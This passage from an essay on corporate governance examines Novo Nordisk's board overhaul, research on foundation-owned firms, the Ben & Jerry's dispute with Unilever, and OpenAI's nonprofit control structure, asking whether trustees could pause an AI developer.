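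His successor as chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, joined a video call with the company's chair, Helge Lund, expecting a routine conversation, and learned that he had to leave. The company announced his departure on 16 May. In its annual report the Foundation describes this as the board's decision, which it supported. But Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* reports that the Foundation itself opened the discussion, asked for more representation on the board and raised the need for a quicker succession. Sørensen began attending board meetings as an observer on the day of the announcement, and the plan was for him to become a director at the annual meeting in March 2026.

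Maziar Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August. On 10 September the company announced a reorganisation that included 9,000 job cuts from a workforce of about 78,400, the largest reduction in its history.

The board and the Foundation then failed to agree on new directors. On 21 October Lund, along with the vice chair and five independent directors, announced that they would not stand again, and the board called a special shareholders' meeting for 14 November. There, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair and two other new directors. A fifth candidate, a former Pfizer executive, had withdrawn for personal reasons.

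The replacement of the board took 24 days from announcement to vote, and the Foundation never had to vote anyone off. Lund said in the announcement by Novo Nordisk (2025) that the board had called the meeting "considering the Foundation's position and control of the majority of votes". Seven directors could see that they would lose a contested vote, so they left before one was held.

The new board was smaller and had closer ties to the Foundation. It had nine members, four of them elected by employees. Novo Nordisk classed only two of the other five as independent, and one of those two, de Jong, also chaired Novonesis, another company that the Foundation controls.

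### The reasons on each side

Both sides supported Doustdar, his plan and some renewal of the board. They disagreed about how many directors should go and how soon. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, while the Foundation wanted what both called a more extensive reconfiguration.

The Foundation thought the board had been too slow to recognise that more patients in the United States were paying for obesity drugs themselves and buying them online. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that it also found the board too cautious about changing management. Sørensen called the American market "our daily bread" and said that making these drugs in very large volumes at very competitive cost would become an advantage. According to BioPharma Dive, he attributed both Wegovy's weaker growth and the September layoffs to the board's slowness. The Novo Nordisk Foundation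 (2025) said that the company's business was changing too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March.

The outgoing directors said much less in public, and their announcement argued only for continuity. They could have made a stronger case. By October they had already replaced the chief executive, approved the reorganisation and offered to bring in new directors. A chief executive less than three months into the job might have benefited from some directors who remembered why the company had made its earlier choices. The Foundation also shared responsibility for the board it criticised, because directors serve one-year terms and none of the seven could have held a seat in 2025 without its votes.

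It is hard to judge how much a faster board would have helped. Novo Nordisk acknowledges in its filing that it lost market share by volume in both obesity and diabetes. A faster board might have started selling to consumers sooner, but it could not have improved the trial results, which had also hurt the share price.

### Objections to the double chairmanship

Sørensen remained chair of the Foundation after he became chair of the company. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen, reporting for Reuters, called the double role unprecedented in the firm's history and described unease among investors. The Foundation concedes that the double role conflicts with the Novo Group Governance Principles, which it had agreed with the companies it controls, but defends the exception as temporary. Sørensen is to serve for no more than two or three years, help the new management restore growth, and find a chair to lead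 the company into the 2030s. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings.

The rule Sørensen is breaking has a practical purpose. In 2024 Novo Holdings bought Catalent, a contract manufacturer, and sold three of its factories to Novo Nordisk for $11.7 billion. At the end of 2025 the two companies had still not confirmed the final price adjustments, and Sørensen, who had chaired Novo Holdings until November, was now chair of Novo Nordisk. Nothing suggests that the price was unfair, but the other shareholders, who own 72% of Novo Nordisk, have an interest in a chair without ties to both sides of such a deal.

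If Sørensen does badly, the Foundation would have to remove him, and he chairs its board. The limit of two or three years is the Foundation's stated intention, so other shareholders can't enforce it with their votes.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund made the most visible protest. *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026) reports that the fund abstained when shareholders elected Sørensen in November 2025, and that in March 2026 it announced it would abstain on his re-election, citing concerns about shareholder protection. Under the fund's voting guidelines, boards should be independent and avoid conflicts of interest. The fund held 1.6% of Novo Nordisk, with roughly half a percent of the votes. It could do little more than register disapproval, because Sørensen would have won by more than three to one even if every outside shareholder had voted against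 him.

The nominations of February 2026 addressed some of the criticism. The company proposed Jan van de Winkel, who co-founded and runs the Danish biotech company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, a former senior executive of the Japanese drugmaker Takeda. It also confirmed Helena Saxon, a director of the fashion retailer H&M, whom the Foundation had named in October (Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans*). These three would bring the number of shareholder-elected directors back to eight, and they have the drug-industry and consumer experience that Sørensen said the old board lacked. But the Foundation still controlled the choice of directors, and Sørensen continued to chair both the Foundation and the company.

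### The company since the overhaul

Novo Nordisk's sales rose 6% to 309.1 billion kroner in 2025, but operating profit was almost flat. In February 2026 the company expected adjusted operating profit to fall by 5% to 13% that year, before currency effects (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

The company then raised that forecast more than once, mainly because a pill version of Wegovy sold very well after its January launch. In the third quarter, obesity sales grew 22%, and the pill brought in about 5.4 billion kroner. By November the company expected full-year sales and adjusted operating profit to be within 2% of the previous year's, up or down (trend, *Wegovy-Nachfrage treibt Novo Nordisk Gewinn an*, 2026). Net profit for the quarter was still 16% lower than a year earlier (dpa-AFX, *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%*, 2026). Calatayud's *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen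 auf Novo* reports that the finance chief is leaving after 27 years and that investors have worried about the next generation of drugs since disappointing data on the obesity treatment CagriSema and on a heart drug.

The new board can take only part of the credit for the pill, which went on sale about two months after the November meeting. The old board oversaw nearly all of its development. The new directors may have improved the launch and the pricing, but the 2026 figures can't separate those effects from the drug's appeal or show what would have happened under the smaller renewal that Lund's board proposed.

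The company has kept to the direction the Foundation wanted. In September 2026 it shortened its everyday name to Novo and adopted new principles, including "competitiveness" and a commitment never to compromise on patient safety and ethics (Novo Nordisk (2026)).

### Whether a lasting owner is a patient one

People often recommend foundation ownership because a foundation can be patient, since nobody can buy it out and it needn't please investors every quarter. Performance studies test that claim using average results for foundation-owned firms. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's 2025 replacement of the board is a single case, but it shows that a permanent owner can still be impatient.

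The Foundation's permanent ownership may even encourage it to intervene. An investment fund that loses faith in Novo Nordisk can sell its shares, but the Foundation can't sell its A shares, so if it thinks the company is failing, its main remedy is to change the people in charge.

A defender of the Foundation could say that replacing the board was consistent with patient ownership. A few companies are dividing up a new market that may last for decades, so an owner thinking about the 2030s has good reason to act before rivals are entrenched. Getting cheaper drugs to patients sooner also fits a charter about health. This is a fair argument, and the Foundation probably believes it. If so, a sincere steward with a medical purpose saw no conflict between that purpose and going faster.

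An impatient owner does limited harm in the drug industry, because regulators decide whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. The Foundation could push for quicker marketing and lower costs without affecting that decision. An AI developer in the United States needs no such approval before it releases a model, so trustees who pressed it to hurry would weaken one of the few checks on it. They might do so in good faith, on the argument that it is safer to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

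The Foundation could have used its votes just as effectively to restrain the company. If it had wanted Novo Nordisk to withdraw a drug, it could have called for new directors and probably had them in place within a month. But the charter doesn't require that kind of restraint, and the people who choose the directors include a former chief executive who had spent sixteen years building the company's sales. Founders who want trustees to slow an AI developer down would have to write that duty into the charter and choose trustees willing to carry it out.

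## Steward-ownership and the record of foundation-owned firms

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Danish foundations control about 1,600 companies. Researchers can therefore study many such owners instead of relying on single cases like Novo Nordisk. Advocates now group foundation ownership with several newer arrangements under the name steward-ownership.

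### Who votes and who gets the money

Steward-ownership rests on two principles. Stewards keep the votes, and profits serve the company's purpose, which in practice means repaying investors, reinvesting or giving to charity, according to *Constitution & Governance* by Greaterthan, a company owned by its working members. Neither principle covers harm, so a company could follow both and still sell a dangerous product, as long as the people who voted for it took none of the profit.

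In the simplest form of foundation ownership, one foundation holds both the votes and the rights to the profits. The Zeiss Foundation owns the German optics group Carl Zeiss and uses the proceeds to meet capital needs, share surpluses with employees and support research and community projects (Schröder and Thomsen 2025, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*). As the owner, it can refuse to sell the group or change the group's articles of association. But Carl Zeiss is a German stock corporation, and the managers of such companies run the business on their own responsibility, so the foundation can't order them to drop a product. It has to work through the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can require them to get its consent for certain kinds of decisions.

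A charitable foundation holds nearly all the capital of Bosch, the German engineering group, but has no votes. A partnership of trustees holds nearly all the votes and has almost no financial stake. Because Bosch is a limited company (a GmbH), whose shareholders can normally give the managers binding instructions, the trustees could block a sale and, in principle, order the company to stop making something. The foundation would lose income if they did, but it couldn't vote against them. At Novo Nordisk, by contrast, the foundation that controls the votes is also partly funded by the company's dividends.

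Patagonia, the American clothing company, made a similar split in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, transferred all the shares to a trust and a nonprofit so that the profits would help fight the climate crisis (Cools and Bueken 2025, *Steward Ownership*). The nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, received 98% of the shares, all non-voting. The trust holds the other 2%, which carry all the votes. It can refuse a sale of the company and replace the directors, but it would normally have to change the board to stop a product that the board wanted to sell.

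American tax law may explain why Patagonia didn't copy Zeiss's foundation ownership. It imposes heavy fines on a foundation with a controlling stake of 20% or more in a business, according to Thomsen and colleagues.

### A veto that covers only the ownership rules

The Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward-ownership, offers companies a golden share. In its model, the stewards hold 99% of the control rights and no economic rights. An independent nonprofit holds the remaining 1%, the veto share. The company's articles require the nonprofit's consent to changes or actions that would undo steward-ownership, such as a sale of the company.

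Under Greaterthan's *Articles of Association*, for example, only co-owners who work full-time for the company and help to run it may hold ordinary shares. The Purpose Foundation holds a single "Guardian Share" with no ordinary vote. The directors need the foundation's consent for decisions such as a liquidation or a sale, but not to launch a product or take on a client, so the veto wouldn't apply if the co-owners started selling something harmful.

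A narrow veto is easy to operate. The Purpose Foundation can hold shares in many companies because it only has to recognise an attempt to sell the company or change the rules, which doesn't require understanding its products. A pause veto would need trustees who can judge whether a model is dangerous, which takes far more time and expertise.

The Purpose Foundation's own governance limits it too. Three people sit on its board, and the companies whose veto shares it holds elect an Entrepreneurs' Council. The board can't change the principles of steward-ownership without the council's consent (Purpose Foundation). This protects the companies from a change of direction by the foundation, but it also gives them a collective say over the rules the foundation enforces. Outside investors have a different worry, because they hold no votes and the veto doesn't stop stewards who neglect the purpose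 while keeping control.

Tony's Chocolonely, a chocolate maker that wants to end child labour in its industry, has a somewhat broader golden share. An independent foundation with three "Mission Guardians" can veto changes to the clauses that set out the company's mission and its rules for buying cocoa, as the law firm Bates Wells' *Tony’s Chocolonely’s golden share model* explains. The veto applies to changes in wording, so the guardians could not use it if the company kept the clauses but bought cocoa from a farm that used child labour.

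### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

Steward-ownership usually takes expensive legal work, and in Germany a shareholder resolution may still undo it, according to taz's *Neue Unternehmensform*. In February 2026 the German justice and finance ministries proposed a new kind of company, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (company with locked assets), to solve both problems.

The ministries' *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) proposes a company with members instead of shareholders. Members can't sell or bequeath their membership, and when they leave they get back at most what they paid in. The company must keep its profits, and its managers may not receive performance-related pay. No change to the articles can remove this asset lock, and auditors from the existing system for cooperatives would check it. If the company closes, any surplus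 goes to another company of the same kind or to the state.

Members would normally have one vote each, but a founder could have extra votes or a veto. The ministries are also considering whether to let founders add further permanent clauses, for example on the company's line of business. A founder might use one to ban a dangerous activity. Such a clause would constrain the company more than a veto because it would not depend on anyone's willingness to use it, but nobody could relax it if the activity later became safe.

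An AI developer that needs billions from investors could hardly use this form, because it couldn't sell shares and could pay lenders only ordinary interest, not part of its profits.

The proposal has moved slowly. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a think tank that opposes it, traces it through the previous government's 2024 growth plan and the 2025 coalition agreement. When the two ministers presented it, the rest of the government had not yet agreed to it, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor*. In July 2026 the Greens asked parliament to introduce the form quickly, and in August the German bar association filed its objections. In November VerkehrsRundschau's *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmen sorgt für Kritik* still referred to it as a planned legal form.

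*Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register by the bar association Deutscher Anwaltverein, argues that a permanent asset lock would make it harder for a company to raise money or pass to its best owner. If these are serious problems, foundation-owned firms, which rarely change hands, should perform worse than other firms.

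### How long foundation-owned firms last

Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others, using accounts from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms survive past 40 years, against 10% of the others. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen making the stronger claim that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies.

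The survival figures need two corrections that the available data can't fully supply, the first of which concerns what counts as the end of a firm. The study treats a firm as gone when it stops filing accounts and the register then lists it as closed, which can follow a bankruptcy or a takeover. A thriving company sold at a high price may therefore be counted as a failure. Foundations seldom sell, so part of the survival gap reflects only that they kept their companies.

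The other correction is for selection bias. Founders usually give a foundation a company that already exists, often about 30 years after starting it. Firms that failed in their first decades never had the chance to become foundation-owned, so they all count as failures of ordinary firms. The researchers therefore also compared only firms that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This removes only part of the bias, because a company given to a foundation at age 50 can't have failed at 40.

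The foundation-owned firms were also larger, with 817 employees on average compared with 38 at the others, and large firms are less likely to close. The study's regressions control for size, industry and profitability, and compare foundation-owned firms with three groups. The table gives the differences for firms that had not made a loss the year before. The percentages in the second row are calculated from the published coefficients.

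| Foundation-owned firms compared with | All other firms | Large firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 10.7 points higher | 8.0 points higher | 6.4 points higher |
| Odds of closing or disappearing in a takeover in a given year | 36% lower | 58% lower | 29% lower, but possibly chance |
| Top managers leaving each year | 0.070 fewer | 0.077 fewer | 0.027 fewer, weak evidence |
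| Score for long-term investment, from 0 to 1 | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

Equity is the part of a company financed by its owners' investments and the profits they leave in it, and the rest is debt. A firm with more equity can lose money for longer before its lenders take over. Similarly, the Guardian's trustees could refuse more once they had an endowment. Foundation-owned firms tend to have both money and a legal lock, so this doesn't show which one kept the Danish firms going.

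Every gap in the table shrinks when the comparison is with family firms. Much of what foundations provide may therefore come from having any committed owner. The advantage in investment is also weaker than the reputation of foundations for patience would suggest, since among large firms they score lower than the others. (The score relies partly on research spending, which unlisted firms often don't report.)

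The results for managers suggest that this patience depends on profits. After a loss-making year, the gap in manager turnover between foundation-owned firms and all other firms closes, and turnover is higher at foundation-owned firms than at family firms. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that this is because families find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. Novo Nordisk was still very profitable when its foundation replaced most of the board, so the Danish averages would not have predicted that decision.

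### Returns, and who chooses a foundation

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that among the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. The study was an early test of an assumption economists have often made, that an owner who can't keep the profits will tolerate waste.

Schröder and Thomsen tested the idea internationally in a working paper they presented at a conference in July 2026. Their sample covers 296 listed firms between 2001 and 2020, 97 of them controlled by a foundation with at least 20% of the votes. They matched the firms by industry and size.

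- Foundation-owned firms earned an average of 12.1% a year on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, and the others 10%. After further adjustments the gap was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points.
- Investors valued them at 1.63 times their assets, against 1.32 for the others.
- Their capital spending was higher by 1.1% of assets, where the average was 7.6%.
- After the 2008 financial crisis their valuations held up better, and they seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the evidence on jobs is weak.

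These results are evidence against the prediction that foundation-owned firms will be badly run, but they don't show that foundation ownership improves a company. Founders have more reason to preserve a strong business than a failing one, so better firms may be more likely to end up with foundations.

Schröder and Thomsen answer that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. The advantage should also fade with time if selection explained it, but firms whose foundations had been in place for more than 45 years did especially well. For younger foundations, the advantage in return on assets was too small to rule out chance.

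But survivorship bias could produce the same pattern. A foundation whose company collapsed in 1980 can't appear in a sample that starts in 2001, and the oldest foundations have had the most time to lose their weak companies. Schröder and Thomsen don't claim a universal causal effect. The Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which have a stake in the answer, helped fund their research. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but a replication by researchers without such funding would be useful.

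The results may also depend on where a company is. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, finds that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Danish foundations are accountable to a public authority, whereas a Delaware purpose trust may have only its enforcer to oversee it.

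### Whether anyone stops a profitable activity

These studies measure whether firms last and how much they earn. None counts how often an owner made a company give up a profitable activity because it was harmful. Such a decision would lower the return on assets, so foundation ownership would look worse in the data if a foundation acted as a safety trustee should.

The nearest evidence comes from *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), which compares listed foundation-owned firms with matched firms from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned firms had better environmental and social ratings and committed to larger emissions cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Cutting emissions can cost money, so this is some sign that foundations accept lower profits to reduce harm. But a company can usually cut its emissions and keep selling the same products, while pausing an AI model stops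 its sale.

The extra equity in foundation-owned firms also matters, because a company with little debt can better afford to stop. But Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash flow. An AI developer that buys its chips with investors' money would not have that cushion during a pause.

Employees could also make a pause harder. *Foundation owned firms* (2020) compares German foundation-owned firms with similar companies and concludes that employees have more power when a foundation owns the firm. That improves job security and may be one reason these firms last. But if stopping a harmful product would eliminate jobs, the foundation would have to overrule the employees it usually protects.

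## Ben & Jerry's independent board against its parent company

Foundations control companies by holding shares. The authority of the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, has not come from shares since 2000, when the consumer goods group Unilever bought the whole company. They relied instead on a contract in which Unilever promised to leave Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand largely to them. The two sides first went to court in 2022.

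### What the merger agreement gave each side

The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had used the company to campaign on subjects such as the Gulf War and gay rights. Unilever paid $43.60 a share in a deal worth $326 million, according to Just Food. The merger agreement is public because Cohen attached it to a court filing, *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

The agreement created a board of 11. Seven were independent directors who chose their own successors each year. A company called Meadowbrook Lane picked two directors, Unilever's American subsidiary Conopco picked one, and the chief executive had the last seat. Conopco became the only shareholder, but it promised to elect whoever each group of directors nominated. It also promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing.

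| Subject | What the board may do | What Unilever may do, through Conopco |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Take "primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing it | Nothing specific; it must not stop the company from meeting its obligations |
| Brand | Stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably finds a conflict with the brand's essential integrity | Nothing specific |
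| Chief executive | Give advice through a committee of two, and take the lead in awarding the incentive pay that depends on social performance | Appoint, dismiss and set the rest of the pay |
| Annual business plan | Review it and try to agree | Decide, if they can't agree |
| Donations, at first $1.1 million a year | Divide the money among the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes | After ten years, stop paying if the foundation's work is no longer reasonably acceptable |
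| Finance, operations and everything else | Nothing | Take "primary responsibility" |

The independent board and Unilever each have "primary responsibility" for certain subjects, but the agreement doesn't specify what happens when those subjects overlap. A political statement on Ben & Jerry's website, for example, is part of the social mission, but it is also a financial matter if it reduces Unilever's sales in another country. The agreement resolves deadlock only over the business plan, in Unilever's favor.

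The brand veto is the board's most definite power, but it covers only actions "by the CEO". It doesn't mention Unilever's own actions, and Ben & Jerry's gave Unilever an international licence on the day of the merger agreement. The board could block an advertisement it disliked, but it couldn't use the veto to make anyone publish a statement. If Unilever stopped a statement the board wanted, the directors had to rely on the vaguer clause about the mission.

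The right to sue was narrower than people thought at the time. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The agreement lets those two directors enforce only its promises about staff benefits and bonuses, jobs, the company's presence in Vermont, its living wage policy and a venture fund. Any director can sue over the appointment and removal of directors. The agreement names nobody to enforce the clauses on the mission and the brand, so that right belongs to the contracting parties, Conopco and its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's.

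### The West Bank sale

The board used its authority for years without going to court. It prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a joint brief by Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the former directors.

In 2021 the board voted to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. Ben & Jerry's said in its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) that Unilever at first recognised the board's right to make this decision. In June 2022, however, Unilever sold the Israeli business without the board's consent to Avi Zinger, who owned the local licensee and could keep selling in the West Bank.

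The board voted five to two to sue and filed its case on 5 July. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and had already closed it (Van Voris, 2022, *Ben & Jerry's independent board votes to sue parent Unilever*). On 22 August Judge Andrew Carter refused a preliminary injunction because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that the sale would cause it irreparable harm, according to Just Food. He refused it even though the merger agreement states that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle the parties to an injunction.

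The directors' part of the agreement gives them no right to advance notice of Unilever's plans, and by the time they went to court the buyer already owned the business.

The two sides settled in December 2022. According to the plaintiffs, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority over the mission, to get its approval for decisions that affected the mission, and to judge the chief executive partly on cooperation with the board. It also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. The dispute had begun with the board's decision about where to sell ice cream, and the plaintiffs don't claim that Unilever reversed the sale.

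### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

The second dispute concerned what the company could say. The plaintiffs allege that in December 2023 the board and the company's managers proposed a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, and that Unilever blocked it and threatened to dismantle the board. They say Unilever blocked three more statements on Gaza within six months. The directors sued in November 2024. They also allege that in January 2025 Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, barred a post for Donald Trump's inauguration because it mentioned Trump.

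Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says that the chief executive, Dave Stever, resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The plaintiffs say Unilever told the board on 3 March 2025 that it would replace him within days, before the advisory committee existed, and gave the directors four days to respond. Even if that is true, the agreement entitled the board only to proper consultation, after which Unilever could still have dismissed him.

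Ben & Jerry's Foundation alleges that in February 2024, before Stever left, ter Kulve told him to fix his board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Stever's annual review criticised him for giving in to the board, although under the settlement his evaluation was supposed to reward cooperation with the directors. The directors had the main say over the part of his incentive pay that depended on social performance, but the parent company set the rest of his pay and could dismiss him.

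Jerry Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the brand's independence had been largely due to the merger agreement, and that this independence was gone.

### New rules on who may sit on the board

Unilever had announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream division (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). The division, including Ben & Jerry's, became independent as The Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Unilever kept 19.9% of the new company.

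Within ten days Magnum had adopted new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board that limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. Mittal, who had joined in 2008, lost her seat immediately, and Magnum told two others to leave by the end of the year. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). The two who remained had links to the parent company or Unilever. The plaintiffs say Magnum also blocked a new director, Chris Miller, days after ter Kulve had called his appointment "excellent news".

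Magnum argues that it lawfully amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws and that the amendments put existing requirements in writing. It reasons that a director who no longer qualifies has not been removed, so no written request was necessary. In *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, Marrow quotes Magnum's statement that the changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with standard practice elsewhere in the group.

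The former directors seem to have the better reading on term limits. The agreement sets one-year terms and doesn't cap how often a director can return. Its term "Ineligible Director" refers to members of the 2000 board who opposed the takeover. The agreement also requires the company to amend its bylaws where necessary to carry out the board's protections, and it would be strange if the same bylaws could cancel them. Magnum has a stronger case on the code of conduct, because the agreement obliges every director to follow Unilever's code.

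### The parent's case

The parent companies argue that they keep ultimate authority and that the social mission must remain nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The agreement does leave them all authority it doesn't give to the board. They also had a commercial reason not to want the brand to campaign on the war in Gaza, because they had customers on every side of it. Fortune (2024) reported that Unilever had lost sales in Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia because of anger over Gaza, and that its chief executive had said the group took no position on the war.

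The plaintiffs reply that Unilever did take a position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that Ben & Jerry's campaigned on wars before Unilever bought it. The nonpartisan argument also applies better to a post that names a president than to one that calls for a ceasefire.

The audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation that Unilever ordered in 2025 is harder to judge. Unilever had given the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. Mittal chaired the board that allocated the donations and was also a trustee of the foundation that received much of the money. Any owner could reasonably question that, and the merger agreement made later payments depend on the foundation's performance. Unilever also held back most of the money due in May 2025, then had a law firm investigate Mittal.

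The former chair has sued Unilever for defamation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026), her complaint alleges that Unilever threatened that unless she left, it would tell the public it was ousting her for financial misconduct. The foundation says that the audit was the first in 24 years, that it came after the directors had expanded their lawsuit, and that it found no wrongdoing. It also says Unilever has refused to hand over the report. Outsiders can't check either side's claims without the report, but if Unilever had found serious misconduct, it would have had good reason to show the directors the evidence.

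### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the plaintiffs' claims and part of an eighth, including those about political statements. He saw a tension between the clauses that give the board authority and those that limit its power to sue, but held that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He therefore did not need to decide whether Unilever had censored anyone.

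The surviving claims concerned money and board seats. The plaintiffs can still pursue $2.5 million under the 2022 settlement and the payments to Canaan. Former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, which fits the only part of the board's protections that individual directors can enforce under the agreement. The judge also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and said it intended to replace its foundation. *The Ben & Jerry's Foundation may cease operations* (Van Rompaey, 2026) reports that Magnum had already cut off the foundation's funding and evicted it from its offices. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen thinks the company added the directors improperly, and that a spokesperson replied that the appointments give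 it "the right governance as per the merger agreement". If the former directors win, the court will have to deal with the fact that other people now hold their seats.

Fortune (2026) reports that Cohen has instead threatened a customer boycott of all Magnum's brands unless the company sells Ben & Jerry's to investors who share the brand's mission. One investor, NorthStar, told Reuters that the social mission was what made the brand valuable. If NorthStar is right, winning the dispute may eventually cost Magnum money.

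### How the parent got around the board

Unilever owned the business, so it could sell part of it to a buyer that had never signed the merger agreement. The board might have been safer if an independent trust had owned the trademark and licensed it to Unilever on conditions. The Tata trusts' veto had a similar gap for subsidiaries, so a pause veto would need to cover a developer's affiliates and licensees.

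Unilever also controlled most of the money. It had final say over the budget and could withhold the donations that gave the board some influence outside the company. The agreement covers legal fees only for the two people who can enforce the promises about staff and the venture fund. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, must pay its trustees' legal costs when they sue it, and any single trustee can bring a case.

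The board relied on managers hired by Unilever to carry out every decision. Nearly all its powers depended on the chief executive's cooperation, and Unilever could replace a chief executive who cooperated.

Finally, the directors held their seats because the sole shareholder had promised to elect them. A separate class of shares with its own vote on changes to its rights would have been harder to get around than that promise. The rule on amending the merger agreement is weak too. It requires the approval of most of the directors who were serving in April 2000 and are still on the board, but does not cover what happens once none of them is left.

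A clause letting any director enforce the whole agreement would have fixed the defect that decided the 2026 ruling, and the founders could probably have obtained one when Unilever was competing to buy the company. But the clause would only have let the directors take their case to trial, which would have been too late for the post about Trump that they wanted to publish on the day of his inauguration. The court was still deciding who could sue 19 months after that day.

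## The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI

At OpenAI, a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation controls the commercial company, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent directors had a contract with a commercial parent. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model. This power is closer to a pause veto than that of Anthropic's trust, which works mainly by choosing directors.

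### A nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

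Training large models cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. It capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their investment, and owed anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

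The nonprofit's board fully controlled the subsidiary. Investors could not vote the directors out, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chair of the board, and he resigned.

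The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to an article on techyes. It gave no examples at the time. Toner said the following year that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter.

The investors could not overrule the board, but they could hold back money, and several pressed for Altman's return. His dismissal also put in doubt a planned purchase of employees' shares, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team, and it was ready to hire their colleagues as well. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back.

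By then the board had appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Late on 21 November it agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors.

The directors gave way even though they still had their legal power. If they had held out, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's work. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that this would be worse than giving way.

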